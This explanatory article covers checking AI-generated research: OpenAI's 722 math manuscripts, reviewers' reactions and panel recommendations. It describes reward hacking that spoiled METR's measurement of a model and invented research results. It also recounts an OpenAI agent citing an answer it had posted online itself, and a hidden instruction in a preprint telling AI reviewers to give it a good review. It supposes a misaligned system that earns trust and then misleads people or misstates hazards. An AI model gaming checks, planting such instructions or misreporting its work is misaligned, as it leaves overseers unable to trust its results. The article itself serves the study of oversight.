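Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Reactions to the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the papers as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better.

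In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it labelled at least one prominent result a serious hallucination. The result may still be correct, because the reviewing model could be wrong, so people who use one AI system to check another still need a way to settle disagreements.

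Finding these results may have taken much less work than checking them will. Business Standard reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At one week per manuscript, one specialist would need nearly 14 years to check all 722. Checking a result is easier than finding it only when the result is in a form that is easy to check, and long informal proofs often aren't.

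### What the mathematicians' panel recommended

The advisory group that OpenAI announced in September published its recommendations a week before the release. Its nine members, who include Gowers, Hairer and Wood, accept no payment. They asked other mathematicians for advice and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to formalise proofs as far as possible and to state clearly which ones they have not formalised. It also asks them to search the literature for related ideas, and to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.

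The group wants companies to explain how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The failures matter because a low error rate over all the attempts can become a much higher one among the results a company chooses to publish. If the model really solved 335 of the problems and wrote a convincing but false proof for 1% of the other 3,665, about 37 of the 372 apparent successes, or a tenth, would be false.

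OpenAI followed part of the advice. It released estimates of the computing power, statistics on the problems it had attempted and summaries of some of the reasoning, but it did not name the model or publish the prompts. It also put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository, although the group had recommended one that no AI company controls. The group has not endorsed the findings. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose several of the questions itself, because they are so specialised or go against what experts believed. If so, the release would be better evidence of what an AI system does when it sets its own agenda.

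The group also wants the company to help pay for efforts to understand results that nobody understands, without directing those efforts. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard later in October took a similar view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice and holds authors responsible for their claims even after a computer has checked them. It also recommends that universities give credit for turning an AI system's verified proof into something people can read. Otherwise, specialists would have little reason to spend months explaining a proof credited to someone else.

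### Why a misaligned source is harder to check

OpenAI has not said that the model behind the manuscripts tried to pass off false proofs. A misaligned model may produce the mistakes that its checkers are worst at noticing, whereas a model that is only error-prone makes mistakes without regard to how people will check them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards passing review also rewards work whose flaws reviewers miss.

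Suppose that 10% of a source's claims are true, and that a check passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The share of passed claims that are true is

t · s / (t · s + (1 − t) · f)

where t is the share of all claims that are true, s is the share of true claims that pass and f is the share of false claims that pass. Out of 1,000 claims, 90 true ones and 45 false ones pass, so two-thirds of what passes is true. If the source learns to get half its false claims through, 450 of them pass, and only a sixth of what passes is true. The table adds what happens when people check everything twice.

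| Source and check | True claims passed | False claims passed | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone, one check | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Error-prone, two independent checks | 81 | about 2 | 97% |
| Misaligned, one check | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| Misaligned, two checks with the same weakness | 81 | 450 | 15% |

A second reviewer catches most of the honest mistakes that get past the first. But if the source has learned a weakness the reviewers share, a second check does slight harm, because it rejects some true claims and no additional false ones. People who had measured the 5% figure on honest mistakes would also badly overestimate their own reliability, because they would still believe that two-thirds of the approved claims were true.

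Anyone can catch an invented reference by looking it up. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* cites an analysis by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who found that about one in 277 biomedical papers published in early 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. AI writing tools are a likely cause. Looking up the reference would not have caught the OpenAI agent that put its own answer about lakes online and then cited it, because that reference did exist.

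A source can also contain text meant to manipulate its reviewer. The same page describes a preprint in which Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found an instruction telling any AI system reviewing the paper to give it a good review. The instruction was hidden in tiny letters that matched the colour of a graph. A journal had published the paper and has since retracted it. A research system rewarded for good reviews might learn to write such an instruction, which carelessness would never produce.

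A good track record is weaker evidence when the source is misaligned. If an error-prone system has been right in 99 of 100 checked cases, people can reasonably expect it to do about as well in similar cases. But a misaligned system with lasting goals could be accurate 99 times to earn trust and then mislead people about the one result that affected its goals. People could make this harder by varying their checks, keeping some secret from the system, and examining a few results in much greater depth without warning. Checking proofs in Lean avoids most of the problem, but only for claims that people can state exactly.

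### A measurement spoiled by cheating

Reward hacking has already made it hard to measure what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports three results, which depend on how METR treated the cheating.

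| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes gives the model as much credit for finding a loophole as for doing the work. Leaving them out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. As a result, the middle estimate had a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

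It still concluded that the model was not significantly better than others at software and research work and could not fully automate AI research. So people can reach a broad judgement even when a precise measurement fails. But forecasting how fast AI will speed up technology requires the precise measurement, and some cheating may have gone undetected. Buntz adds that OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and invented research results in its documentation for the model.

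### Research that runs but doesn't convince

AI systems can also do every checkable part of a project correctly and still produce poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

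Two projects are too few to show how often this happens. The original authors may have preferred their own approach, but they were also unusually well placed to notice what was missing. The agents succeeded at the work a computer could test but failed at the part that needed an expert's judgement, where a misaligned system could also most easily pass off weak research as good.

### When a true result is dangerous

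A result can pass every check for correctness and still be dangerous. Confirming that a harmful method works makes it more dangerous, because anyone who wants to misuse it no longer has to wonder whether it is worth trying.

Checking a result may also require people to create the hazard. The only way to be certain that a new toxin is as poisonous as an AI system predicts is to make some and test it. Urbina and colleagues did not do this, but even an untested list of likely poisons is hazardous. Ideas present the same difficulty. To judge whether a new factoring method threatened encryption, somebody would have to see the method or watch it work, and would then have knowledge that others might want to steal.

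The best ways to catch mistakes can also spread dangerous knowledge. Publishing the prompts and the reasoning, as the mathematicians' panel recommends, lets many people look for errors in a theorem, but doing the same for a weapon would help people build it. Keeping a result secret leaves fewer people to find its errors, which is one of the complaints critics made about the Yang–Mills committee. A small group cleared to study a dangerous finding would have to catch both honest mistakes and deception without much outside help.

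A misaligned system could exploit this by playing down the risk of a technology to get people to build it, or by exaggerating the danger of a result so that only a few reviewers examine it. People should therefore not rely on a system's own description of how hazardous its findings are.

Reviewers can reduce the risk by assessing a finding in stages. They can first ask what kind of result it is and what it could be used for, and request more detail only if they need it to decide. They can also limit who has access and delay publication until defences exist. Reviewers who stop early will sometimes withhold a harmless discovery, but continuing until they are certain may leave them with a working version of whatever they were worried about.
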